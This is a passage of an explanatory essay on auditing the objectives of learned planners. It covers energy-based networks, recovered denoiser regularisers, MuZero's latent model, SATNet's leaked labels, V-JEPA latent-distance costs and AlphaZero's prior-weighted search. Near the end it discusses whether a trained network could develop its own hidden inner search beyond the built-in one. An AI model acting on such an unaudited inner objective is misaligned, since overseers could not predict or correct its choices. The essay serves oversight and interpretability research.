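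The guarantee weakens when several such layers form a loop. With two layers, the result is still the exact solution of a convex problem, which includes a penalty for differences between the layers' values. With three or more, values pass around the loop in only one direction, so the connections between layers aren't symmetric. Xie and colleagues say the output can then be treated "loosely" as a minimiser. They also prove that these deeper networks include every ordinary feedforward network as a special case, so having an objective in this loose sense can't be very informative by itself.

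Their image classification experiments used five layers. The table compares their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with that of other networks.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, single convolution | 172,000 | 74.0% | Not guaranteed |
| Monotone, several resolutions | 1 million | 89.0% | None of the convex kind above |
| Xie and colleagues, five layers | 162,000 | 85.7% | Loose |
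| Xie and colleagues, five layers | 1.4 million | 91.0% | Loose |
| ResNet-18, an ordinary network | 10 million | 92.9% | Not guaranteed |

Using the weights twice evidently didn't ruin performance. But the table includes no network with an exact objective, so it can't show how much an exact guarantee would reduce performance.

Even the loose objective was useful for changing the network. Xie and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the hidden values, which amounts to adding a layer. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 to 10, the average squared size fell from over 10 to 1.56 to 0.82, as a reader of the objective would have expected. Accuracy stayed between 86.7% and 87.6%.

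### Attention with an energy

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent a text or image as a list of vectors called tokens. In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key. The layer updates each token with information from the others, mostly from those whose keys match its query. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that this update lowers an energy function if the keys are fixed patterns stored in memory.

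In a transformer, though, the keys change along with the tokens. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, therefore started from an energy and derived the layer from it. With one set of queries and keys, the attention part is

$$E_{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_C \log \sum_{B \ne C} \exp(\beta\, k_B \cdot q_C)$$

where $q_C$ is the query of token $C$, $k_B$ is the key of token $B$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best matches dominate. The energy is low when every token's query matches the keys of a few others. Its gradient contains ordinary attention, but also a term that ordinary attention lacks, through which a token responds to the tokens whose queries match its own key. As in the small networks above, influence has to run both ways for there to be an energy.

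A second energy term is low when a token resembles one of a set of learned patterns. Hoover and colleagues replaced the usual stack of different layers with one block applied repeatedly, and proved that the total energy never rises if the updates are small enough to be treated as continuous. They trained the network to take photographs with half of the patches hidden and fill them in over 12 steps. The learned patterns are partly readable, because the network's own decoder can display each one as a small image patch. But how the energy depends on the way patches fit together is mostly determined by the query and key weights, which have no such pictures.

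Ordinary transformers don't have this guarantee. *YuriiFormer* (2026) describes an attention layer as a gradient step on an energy, but two learned transformations then modify that step. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) likewise treats each part of a layer as a single step on an energy, not as a search for its minimum. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in *NRGPT* that the layers would all need the same weights to be successive steps on one energy. Their own energy-based language model meets that condition, but the further restrictions that guarantee that the energy falls "don't necessarily lead to the best performing models".

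### Recovering the function a denoiser minimises

The most complete guarantee comes from learned proximal networks, which Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023), in *What's in a Prior?*, developed for image restoration. They first build a network $\psi$ that outputs a single number and is convex in its input, which they ensure by keeping certain weights from going negative. The denoiser is the gradient of this network, $f = \nabla \psi$. Its Jacobian consists of second derivatives of $\psi$, so it is always symmetric. Because $\psi$ is convex, a theorem from 2020 also guarantees that the denoiser solves an optimization problem:

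$$f(y) = \arg\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x - y \rVert^2 + R(x)$$

In words, it returns an image that is both close to the noisy image $y$ and realistic according to $R$. Nobody writes $R$ or trains it directly, but its value follows from the network:

$$R(f(y)) = y^\top f(y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert f(y) \rVert^2 - \psi(y)$$

For example, suppose the data are single numbers and the denoiser moves every number towards zero by 1, stopping at zero. It turns 3 into 2, and $\psi(3)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 1)^2 = 2$, so the formula gives $R(2) = 6 - 2 - 2 = 2$. The same calculation gives $R(x) = x$ for other positive outputs, and by symmetry the hidden objective penalises every number by its distance from zero. To find $R$ for a chosen image, auditors first have to find the noisy image that the denoiser would turn into it, which is another convex problem.

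The architecture guarantees that some $R$ exists, but not that it is the one Fang and colleagues wanted, which measures how improbable an image is by the negative logarithm of its probability. They tested whether networks learn this $R$ using numbers drawn from a distribution for which the correct $R$ is the distance from zero, as in the example. Networks trained on squared or absolute error had an exact objective, but it was the wrong function. Networks trained with a new loss, which mainly rewards outputs very close to the original, learned nearly the correct $R$. They prove that in the limit this loss recovers the correct $R$ exactly, up to a constant that doesn't affect the denoiser.

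The guarantee reduced accuracy very little. Fang and colleagues restored 20 blurred photographs of faces at four combinations of blur and noise, and measured quality in decibels, where higher is better. Their network was always within 0.2 decibels of the best method, which also uses a gradient-based denoiser, and it beat DnCNN by 0.4 to 0.8 decibels. On CT scans reconstructed from limited data, it scored 34.1, compared with 34.8 for a method trained for that scanning setup and 33.5 for a general one.

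$R$ can also be used with a new task, because a separate term in the objective describes the measurements. The team used one network trained on CT images both to reconstruct CT scans and to recover scans from a small number of compressed measurements. On the second task, it clearly beat the other general method.

It is harder to say whether anyone can understand $R$. For handwritten digits, its value rose as the team added noise or blur. It also rose and then fell as they gradually blended one digit into another, which makes sense because a half-and-half mixture doesn't look like a digit. These are good signs, but they only test $R$ at chosen points, and $R$ is still a neural network. If a CT scan contained both a rare tumour and a scanner fault, an auditor could find that $R$ gives it a high penalty but couldn't tell from that number which of them was responsible.

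## Whether the objective's inputs mean what their names say

The input to the regulariser that Fang and colleagues recovered is an image, which a person can look at. Many planners instead score a latent state. Their objective may be as short as "maximise the predicted value" or "minimise the distance to the goal", but an auditor still has to find out what the numbers in the latent state represent.

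### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans with tree search but doesn't know the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k)$$

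The representation function $h_\theta$ turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g_\theta$ takes a latent state and an imagined move and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f_\theta$ takes a latent state and returns a policy prior $p^k$ and a value $v^k$. The search uses only these outputs, so the program never predicts what the board will look like.

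Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs the dynamics function through the moves that the players made, and compares the predictions with three targets:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \right] + c \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The reward target $u$ is the reward the game gave. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target $\pi$ comes from how often the search tried each move. The last term keeps the weights small. $K$ was 5.

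No term in the training loss compares the latent state with the board. The paper says that this state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". We could scramble the latent coordinates with any invertible function, so that $h_\theta$ scrambles its output, $f_\theta$ unscrambles its input, and $g_\theta$ does both. If the networks are flexible enough to do this, every reward, value and move stays the same, and only the penalty on the weights can change. So an auditor who works out what the twelfth coordinate means in one training run can't expect it to mean the same in the next. The latent state can also leave things out. If a stone on a Go board can no longer affect the result or the choice of move, the loss doesn't penalize $h_\theta$ for omitting its position.

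MuZero still played well. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go, even though AlphaZero was given the rules.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model of this kind has to get right. A planner uses a model to look one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \right]$$

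Here $A$ is the action policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state according to the model, and $v$ is a function that assigns a value to every state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of such functions if they give the same $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a robot's action leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and these rooms have values of 0 and 10. A false model predicts that the action always leads to room Z, which has a value of 5. The true model and the false one both give the action a value of 5 (ignoring rewards and discounting), so they are value equivalent for this $v$. A safety check that used the false model to predict the robot's location would get the wrong room. If an engineer then changes the task so that X and Y both have a value of 4 and Z has a value of 0, the true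 model gives the action a value of 4 and the false one gives it 0.

Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out, and only the true model is left once there are enough of them, but that can take many. With 100 states, four actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. Requiring equivalence for four independent policies and ten independent functions could still leave as many as 36,000, according to a bound that Grimm and colleagues prove. Fixing the model completely would take 100 functions.

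They present this freedom as an advantage because a model of limited size can ignore whatever doesn't matter for the task. They count value iteration networks among the systems that benefit, which fits how those networks represented a wall as a square with a large negative reward. The freedom is a drawback for an auditor, who may want to check the very details that don't affect the task's reward.

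MuZero's model doesn't fully achieve even value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the video game Breakout. They ran the same sequences of actions through the learned model and the real game, and compared the total rewards. The model's predictions were nearly exact over very short sequences, but the errors grew over longer ones, even for the agent's usual behaviour, which had supplied the training data. Errors also tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate value estimates for policies that the same agent learned later.

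He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, so that the search tried all moves evenly, and estimated values by random play inside the model. In the pole game, this search did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and in the other two games it failed completely. The policy prior normally keeps the search on familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. So MuZero's "predicted reward" mainly predicts reward for behaviour close to what the agent already does. It is least reliable for unusual plans, including possibly dangerous ones that an auditor would want to check.

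### SATNet and the leaked labels

The MuZero paper makes no claim about what its latent coordinates mean. The SATNet paper names its variables, and for a while the results seemed to confirm that the names were accurate.

SATNet, from Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. It is based on a problem called MAXSAT, which asks for the true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible:

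$$\max_{v} \; \left( \text{number of clauses } j \text{ with } s_{ij} v_i = 1 \text{ for at least one } i \right)$$

Each $v_i$ is 1 for true and $-1$ for false. The number $s_{ij}$ is 1 if clause $j$ contains variable $i$, $-1$ if it contains the variable's negation, and 0 if it contains neither. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its parts holds. Sudoku has 729 variables, one for each digit in each cell, and a clause might be "the first cell isn't 5 or the second cell isn't 5". Training has to find the numbers $s_{ij}$, which gradient descent can adjust because the layer solves a continuous approximation of the problem.

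After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles without the rules, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. Its designers then replaced the digits with pictures of handwritten digits. A convolutional network read the pictures and passed its guesses to SATNet, and the combined system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. The designers estimated a limit of about 75%, because a network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly would read every given digit correctly in only about that share of typical puzzles. Using only solved puzzles, the system had apparently learned both the rules of Sudoku and how to recognize handwritten digits.

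Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training code leaked the digit labels. The layer outputs all 81 cells, including the ones already filled in, and the training loss compared every cell with the solution. If the puzzle contains symbols, the layer copies the given digits unchanged, so they add nothing to the loss. If it contains pictures, the layer copies the convolutional network's predictions for those cells, so the loss trained that network to read digits from labelled examples, as in ordinary supervised learning.

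Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and trained each version ten times. The table shows the average share of new puzzles each version solved.

| Puzzle | Original code | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Digits as symbols | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits as pictures | 11.9% | 0% |

Without the leak, the convolutional network never identified digits better than chance. The original code scored far below the published 63.2% because eight of the ten runs failed completely even with the leaked labels.

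They also proposed an easier test. A network takes an image of one handwritten digit and sets ten input variables, which the layer has to turn into ten output variables that identify the digit. With careful settings, such as a slower learning rate for the network than for the layer, SATNet reached 99%. But even a perfect score wouldn't show what the input variables mean. The network could set variable 7 whenever the image shows a 3, as long as the layer learns to translate variable 7 back to 3. There are $10!$, or 3,628,800, ways to assign the digits to the input variables, and all of them allow a perfect score.

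Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) repaired part of this in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*. They added a stage of training on the pictures without labels, after which SATNet reached full accuracy with no leak. *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023) addresses the other half of the problem, which is getting explicit logical rules out of the layer. A rule such as "variables 3 and 12 are never both true" may be exactly right, but an auditor also needs to know which pictures make variable 3 true. That is easy to test for digits, because anyone can label them.

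### A robot that minimises the distance to a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC, the predecessor of RoboJEPA, has an objective that sounds much easier to understand. Its designers trained an encoder on a large collection of videos, froze its weights, and then trained a world model on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. Like RoboJEPA's planner, its planner uses the cross-entropy method to minimise

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

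which is the distance between the latent state that the world model predicts after $T$ actions and that of the goal image. The prediction starts from the current latent state $z_k$ and the measured position $s_k$ of the arm and gripper. Each latent state contains about 360,000 numbers. The search used 800 samples in each of ten rounds, looked only one action ahead and took 16 seconds per action.

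*V-JEPA 2* reports tests in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. The robot arm reached its target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. For the pick-and-place trials, the team supplied the final image and two intermediate ones, which showed the object in the gripper and near its destination. Zholus and colleagues later gave RoboJEPA only the final image. Their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps but only 27% of pick-and-place trials.

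Some of the inputs to V-JEPA 2-AC depended on the camera's position. The world model had to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" were for the robot, often without the robot's base in view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### What the distance measures

The formula treats a small latent distance as a sign that the scene is close to the goal. In *DOCK*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested this in simulated kitchens where a robot had to put an object in its place. For each task, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in the simulator, so errors in a world model couldn't affect the result. They then ranked the outcomes twice, once by latent distance to the goal image and once by the object's real distance to its goal.

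The two rankings were almost unrelated. On images without the robot arm, the rank correlation was at most 0.11 for six frozen encoders, including ones from the V-JEPA family, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Comparing the centres of the object's pixels instead gave 0.87. In a separate test with the arm visible, the background accounted for 64% of the latent distance from one encoder, the robot for 33% and the object for 2.8%.

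A planner using V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder and world model placed the object in 1 of 21 tasks. With perfectly simulated outcomes in place of the world model's predictions, it succeeded in 6, while a planner that minimised the object's true distance succeeded in 15. Better predictions helped, but the planner still failed most of the tasks because its score measured the wrong thing. A perfect world model wouldn't fix this fault, which is different from the exploitation of model errors.

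In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found the same bias by moving a simulated arm and object separately. Moving only the hand by 5 centimetres raised the latent distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object out of place. Even with exact simulation, the planner solved none of 72 episodes that involved objects. It solved 65 of them when the researchers replaced the final goal image with one from 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. Matching the arm's next recorded position tends to move the object along with it, which may also be why V-JEPA 2-AC did well with intermediate images. That planner's objective is closer to "make the arm look like the arm in the photograph" than to "put the cup on the plate".

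The distance can also mislead in tasks without an arm. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWM, a small world model that learns its own encoder, on a task where a dot must move between two rooms through a doorway. The researchers placed the dot at points all over the floor and computed the score at each. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the latent distance rose with the length of the path to the goal. Farther away it didn't, and the planner got trapped in some distant regions with low scores. The planner reached 91% of goals 25 steps away but only 27% of those 75 steps away.

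*Progress-JEPA* (2026) explains such failures simply: these models learn to predict the near future, and nothing in their training makes latent distance reflect the number of steps to a goal. The problem is often fixable. When You and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance with the length of a path through latent states from the training data, success on the farthest goals rose from 27% to 95%. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) kept the encoder and world model fixed and trained a small adapter on the latent states, which raised success from 54% to 98% in a similar task. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, shapes the latent space during training so that distance approximates the cost of reaching the goal.

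### The pointers problem

The researchers in these experiments could tell the distance was wrong because a simulator gave them the object's true position. Most things people care about don't come with a true value to compare against. John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting a learned search, calls this general difficulty the pointers problem.

People care about things like a friend's wellbeing or the health of a forest. These are variables in people's own models of the world, inferred from what they see. An AI system's objective can use only the variables in the system's model, so someone has to find the one that matches what the person had in mind. The system may not have one, since it might predict a forest very accurately from its trees, soil and weather without any variable for the forest's health. The person's concept may also be confused or fail to match anything real, in which case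 better predictions won't settle what the objective should count.

Value equivalence makes it less likely that the objective's inputs mean what their names say, because a model that keeps only what affects its training reward is not trained to represent anything else people value.

### A fixed cost with changing inputs

Finding the right variable once may not be enough if the system keeps learning. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost never changes, but the world model could keep training. A reader of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* worried that the world model might be a shifting, inscrutable mess, and asked how anyone could reliably point to anything in it.

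Suppose a latent state has two coordinates, the distance in metres from a knife to the nearest person and the brightness of the room. The fixed cost is $\max(0, 1 - z_1)$, which penalises plans that bring the knife within a metre of someone. With the knife 0.3 metres away and a brightness of 5, the latent state is $(0.3, 5)$ and the cost is 0.7. Further training then happens to swap the coordinates. The world model predicts as well as before, but the same scene is now $(5, 0.3)$ and the cost is zero. The formula is unchanged, but it now penalises brightness below 1 and ignores the knife's distance.

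Engineers could retrain the cost whenever the encoder changes. MuZero does something similar by training all three of its functions together. But then the cost is no longer fixed, and someone has to check after every update that it still means the same thing.

An objective that measures the distance to a goal image is less fragile, as long as the current encoder also processes the goal image. Swapping two coordinates affects both latent states in the same way, so the distance between them doesn't change. But stretching a coordinate can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose one plan misses the goal by 1 in position and another misses it by 0.5 in brightness. The planner chooses the second. If training multiplies the brightness coordinate by 10, the second plan's distance becomes 5 and the planner chooses the first.

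### Freezing, decoding and labelling

V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA use frozen encoders, which prevents this drift. But freezing an encoder doesn't make its latent state suitable for the objective. All six encoders in the kitchen experiments were frozen, and distances between their latent states were still nearly useless for placing objects. Engineers may also replace a frozen encoder. Zholus and colleagues chose a newer version for RoboJEPA because world models built on V-JEPA 2 didn't improve predictably with scale. A cost function fitted to the old coordinates would have needed refitting.

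Another reply is to decode the latent states into something people can look at. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network that turns RoboJEPA's predictions into video, so an overseer could in principle watch a plan before the robot carries it out. But this decoder is a generative model that receives features for only one frame in four and generates the three in between, so a convincing detail in the video might come from the decoder rather than the prediction. A decoder also can't recover what the encoder left out, and *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) finds that encoders can omit physical variables that planning needs.

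An accurate decoder has a further limitation, which Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, describe precisely. It shows what a latent state contains but not how much each part affects the score. Suppose the latent state is $(10b,\, 0.1p)$, where $b$ is brightness and $p$ is an object's position. A decoder can multiply the second coordinate by 10 and recover $p$ exactly. But the squared distance between two latent states is

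$$100\,(\Delta b)^2 + 0.01\,(\Delta p)^2$$

so a change in brightness counts 10,000 times as much as an equal change in position. They prove that a simple linear decoder can recover the task's state perfectly while the correlation between latent distances and real distances is as close to zero as one likes. LeWM came close to this in practice. In a task with a cube, probes could recover most of the relevant state, but the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.00.

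Labels can fix the meaning of a variable, as SATNet's leak accidentally showed. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of using them in LeWM. One version learned to predict labelled positions and angles from its latent states, which made the states easy to decode but improved planning less consistently than the other version did. The other learned to make latent distances agree with the labelled ones, and its average success rate rose in all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of the search methods. This suggests that labels improve planning more consistently when they shape the quantity that the planner minimises.

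Liu and Ding obtained labels without human annotators. While a robot holds an object, the object moves with the gripper, so its displacement can be calculated from the robot's joint angles. With a cost function trained on these displacements, the robot placed the object in 15 of 21 tasks, as many as with the true distance. The method still needed the simulator to mark which pixels belonged to the object, and success fell to 12 of 21 with the arm in view. Building objects into the latent state may also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which does this, reports 86.1% success on simulated arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1.

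Positions are among the easiest concepts to label. Nobody has a measurement comparable to joint angles for a friend's wellbeing, and the ratings Byrnes imagined would record only whether someone looked well to the people watching the video.

### Reading the world model by itself

Vendrov's proposal to check plans by reading the world model's predictions might avoid most of these problems, because it doesn't depend on the cost function. But it requires latent states that contain only predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC meets this condition better than MuZero, because its latent states were learned from video, without reward or value targets that would mix evaluation into the predictions.

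LeWM's latent states can reflect the layout of a simple world. A study by You and colleagues applied standard methods for mapping high-dimensional data to these states, and the methods that rely on close neighbours recovered the floor plan of the two rooms. The results for robots conflict. Sakib and colleagues found that a linear probe could locate the object accurately from frozen features, even though the distance between those same features barely depended on the object. Liu and Ding's probes, trained on kitchen scenes, could estimate how close the hand was to an object (a rank correlation of 0.94) but not how close the object was to its destination (0.01). The kitchen scenes may simply have been harder to read.

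Understanding the world model is also not enough to predict what the planner will do with it. In the two-room task, the same latent states led the dot into a trap with one distance measure and to the goal with another, so someone who understood every coordinate would still have needed to examine the score. You et al. were able to do so by computing the score across the whole floor. A kitchen has far too many possible states for this, but an auditor with a simulator can use the method of Liu and Ding, who carried out a few hundred plans from the same starting point and checked whether the score ranked the outcomes in the order its name implies.

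## Whether the built-in search makes the decisions

An auditor could confirm that a planner's score ranks outcomes as its name implies and still mispredict the planner's behaviour, because the search may not determine which action the planner takes. Many strong planners contain a network that has learned to suggest actions. The search starts from those suggestions, and the planner's behaviour depends on how far the search moves away from them.

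AlphaZero is a well-studied example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained it only on games against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a policy prior, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from $-1$ (loss) to $1$ (win). AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs.

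### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The search consists of many short simulations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the steps for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that plays only Go:

1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing each move by the rule below.
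2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once. The program adds the position to the tree and stores the prior for each move from it.
3. The program passes the value back along the path, flipping its sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Every move on the path gets one more visit, and its average value now includes the new estimate.
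4. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training it often chooses at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary.

In step 1 the program uses the same rule as KataGo:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

As before, $Q$ is a move's average value so far, $P$ is its prior, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that move, $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all moves from position $s$, and $c$ is a constant.

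Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B. The prior gives A 90% and B 10%, but B's average value is 0.6 and A's is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $c = 1$ and let the averages stay fixed. After 12 simulations, A has 11 visits and B has 1. A's score is $0.5 + 0.9 \times \sqrt{12}/12$, or about 0.760, and B's is $0.6 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{12}/2$, or about 0.773, so the next simulation tries B. After 16 simulations, A has 14 visits and B has 2, so the program plays A even though B has the higher estimated value.

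Training then uses the results of the search to improve the network. For each position from a game, gradient descent lowers

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the predicted value, $z$ is the actual result, $p$ is the prior, and $\pi$ is the distribution of moves that the search produced, based on its visit counts. The last term keeps the weights small. The network learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will prefer, and the next round of games uses the improved network to guide the search.

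### The penalty for leaving the prior

DeepMind's engineers designed the selection rule by hand, without deriving it from an objective. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what it optimizes. They proved that the shares of visits approximately solve

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y} \left[ \sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{y(a)} \right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}| + N}$$

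Here $y$ is a set of probabilities for the moves, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of moves, and $N$ is the number of simulations from the position. The first sum is the average value. The second is a penalty that is zero when $y$ equals the prior and grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero for any move with a nonzero prior probability. Its weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

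The proof treats the visit counts as if they could change smoothly. The rule then always picks the move for which an extra visit would raise this objective fastest. That move's current share is never above its share in the exact solution, so each new visit tends to close a gap. (The theorem adds one imaginary visit per move to avoid dividing by zero.)

The exact solution is $\bar{\pi}(a) = \lambda_N P(a) / (\alpha - Q(a))$, with $\alpha$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. For the two moves above, it gives these shares:

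| Simulations | Weight of the penalty | Share for A | Share for B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.222 | 84% | 16% | A |
| 100 | 0.098 | 68% | 32% | A |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 22% | 78% | B |

The program switches to B at about 250 simulations. If B were better by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the switch would take about 25,600.

So the objective that the search approximately maximises includes a learned term, even though the designers wrote the search and the rules define winning. An auditor who assumed that the objective was only the estimated result would predict B at every budget and would be wrong at the smaller ones. The averages $Q$ also depend on the prior, because the prior influences which later positions the search examines.

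The penalty needn't conflict with winning, because training fits the prior to earlier searches for winning moves, so the prior mostly favours good moves in familiar positions. In unusual positions, the prior depends on how the network has generalised. If it favours bad moves, a small number of simulations may not be enough to correct it.

Grill and colleagues also built a version of AlphaZero that computes the exact solution instead of relying on visit counts. It outperformed the original in Atari games and control tasks, and its performance suffered much less when it had few simulations. It would also be somewhat easier to audit, since the learned prior appears in the formula that chooses the action.

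### How strong the networks are without search

In Go, search makes a program much stronger. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, so it played the move with the highest prior. It earned an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program earned 5,185 with five seconds per move. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. If the usual formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would beat the full program in about one game in 200,000. The network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

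Chess networks also play well without search. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an openly available chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Leela's networks reached a rating of over 2,600 on the site Lichess without search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) later reported ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 for the same network, in games where it played only other programs and chose its first few moves partly at random.

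Even when the search runs, the learned parts do much of the selecting. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, which then used a handcrafted evaluation, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. This fits Shah's point about retargeting, that much of a planner's skill can lie in generating a few good candidates.

### Where planning helps

The most detailed measurements come from MuZero, which combines AlphaZero's search with a learned model (Schrittwieser and colleagues). In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of this search: computing the network's training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions after training. They trained versions with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban,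 Go on a small board, and control of simulated bodies. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

| What the full search does | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the targets use one step of look-ahead) | 46.7 |
| Computes learning targets | 68.5 |
| Chooses actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and chooses actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training. Search after training was very important in Go and in swinging up a two-jointed arm, but added little in most of the other tasks. In another test, which left out Go, searching after training improved scores by 7.4 percentage points. Raising the search budget to 625 simulations made the median result 4.7 points worse than the normal budget did. When the search used the real game instead of the learned model, extra simulations typically added only about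 2 points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled.

The search didn't need to be deep either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps during training, the resulting policy priors were still reasonably good, even in Sokoban and Go.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that, for many of these tasks, it may be sensible to save computation by dropping the search after training. That would also remove the part an auditor can read most easily. The remaining network would have learned from a search with a known objective, but nothing would check its choices against that objective in a new situation.

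Hamrick and colleagues instead removed the prior, so that the choice of action depended only on the search and the value estimates. They replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in order, and chose the action with the highest value. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the real game. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, but choosing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior with no search.

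They think this happens because value estimates are less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. He and colleagues had seen similar failures without the prior, but those came from errors in the learned world model. Here the world model was exact, so the errors had to come from the value network. A designer therefore can't get a planner that follows its written objective just by deleting the prior, because the prior keeps the search among positions where the value estimates are reliable.

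### Whether a planner would learn a second search

The learned prior would be a more serious concern if the network computing it ran its own search. Hubinger and colleagues thought a built-in search might make this less likely. The reader of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* who doubted that a second optimizer would develop gave a stronger reason: gradient descent finds optimizers because they outcompete the alternatives, and once a system has one, there is no obvious pressure to develop another. The reply was that each module's own job creates that pressure. A third reader was moderately optimistic that designers could tailor the structure of a world model or value function so narrowly to its task that it would not become anything more.

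How much a network would gain from learning its own search, in addition to the built-in one, depends largely on the training loss for each module. AlphaZero's loss compares the network's output from a single pass with the result of the built-in search. That search can't help the network lower the loss, because it produces the target the network has to match. Looking a few moves ahead within the pass would help the network predict what hundreds of simulations will find. In a differentiable controller, by contrast, the training loss scores the final action, so the solver's work leaves less for a second search to add. A world model that only has to predict the next camera image would also gain less from searching for good actions.

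The main reason to doubt that such a network would search is the amount of computation search requires, which *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* emphasises. In the comments, its author also expected AlphaZero's policy network not to search, but was less sure, noting that it "is literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search". Leela's network is a good test of these predictions because it learned from moves that an earlier network chose using tree search.

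### Look-ahead in a single pass

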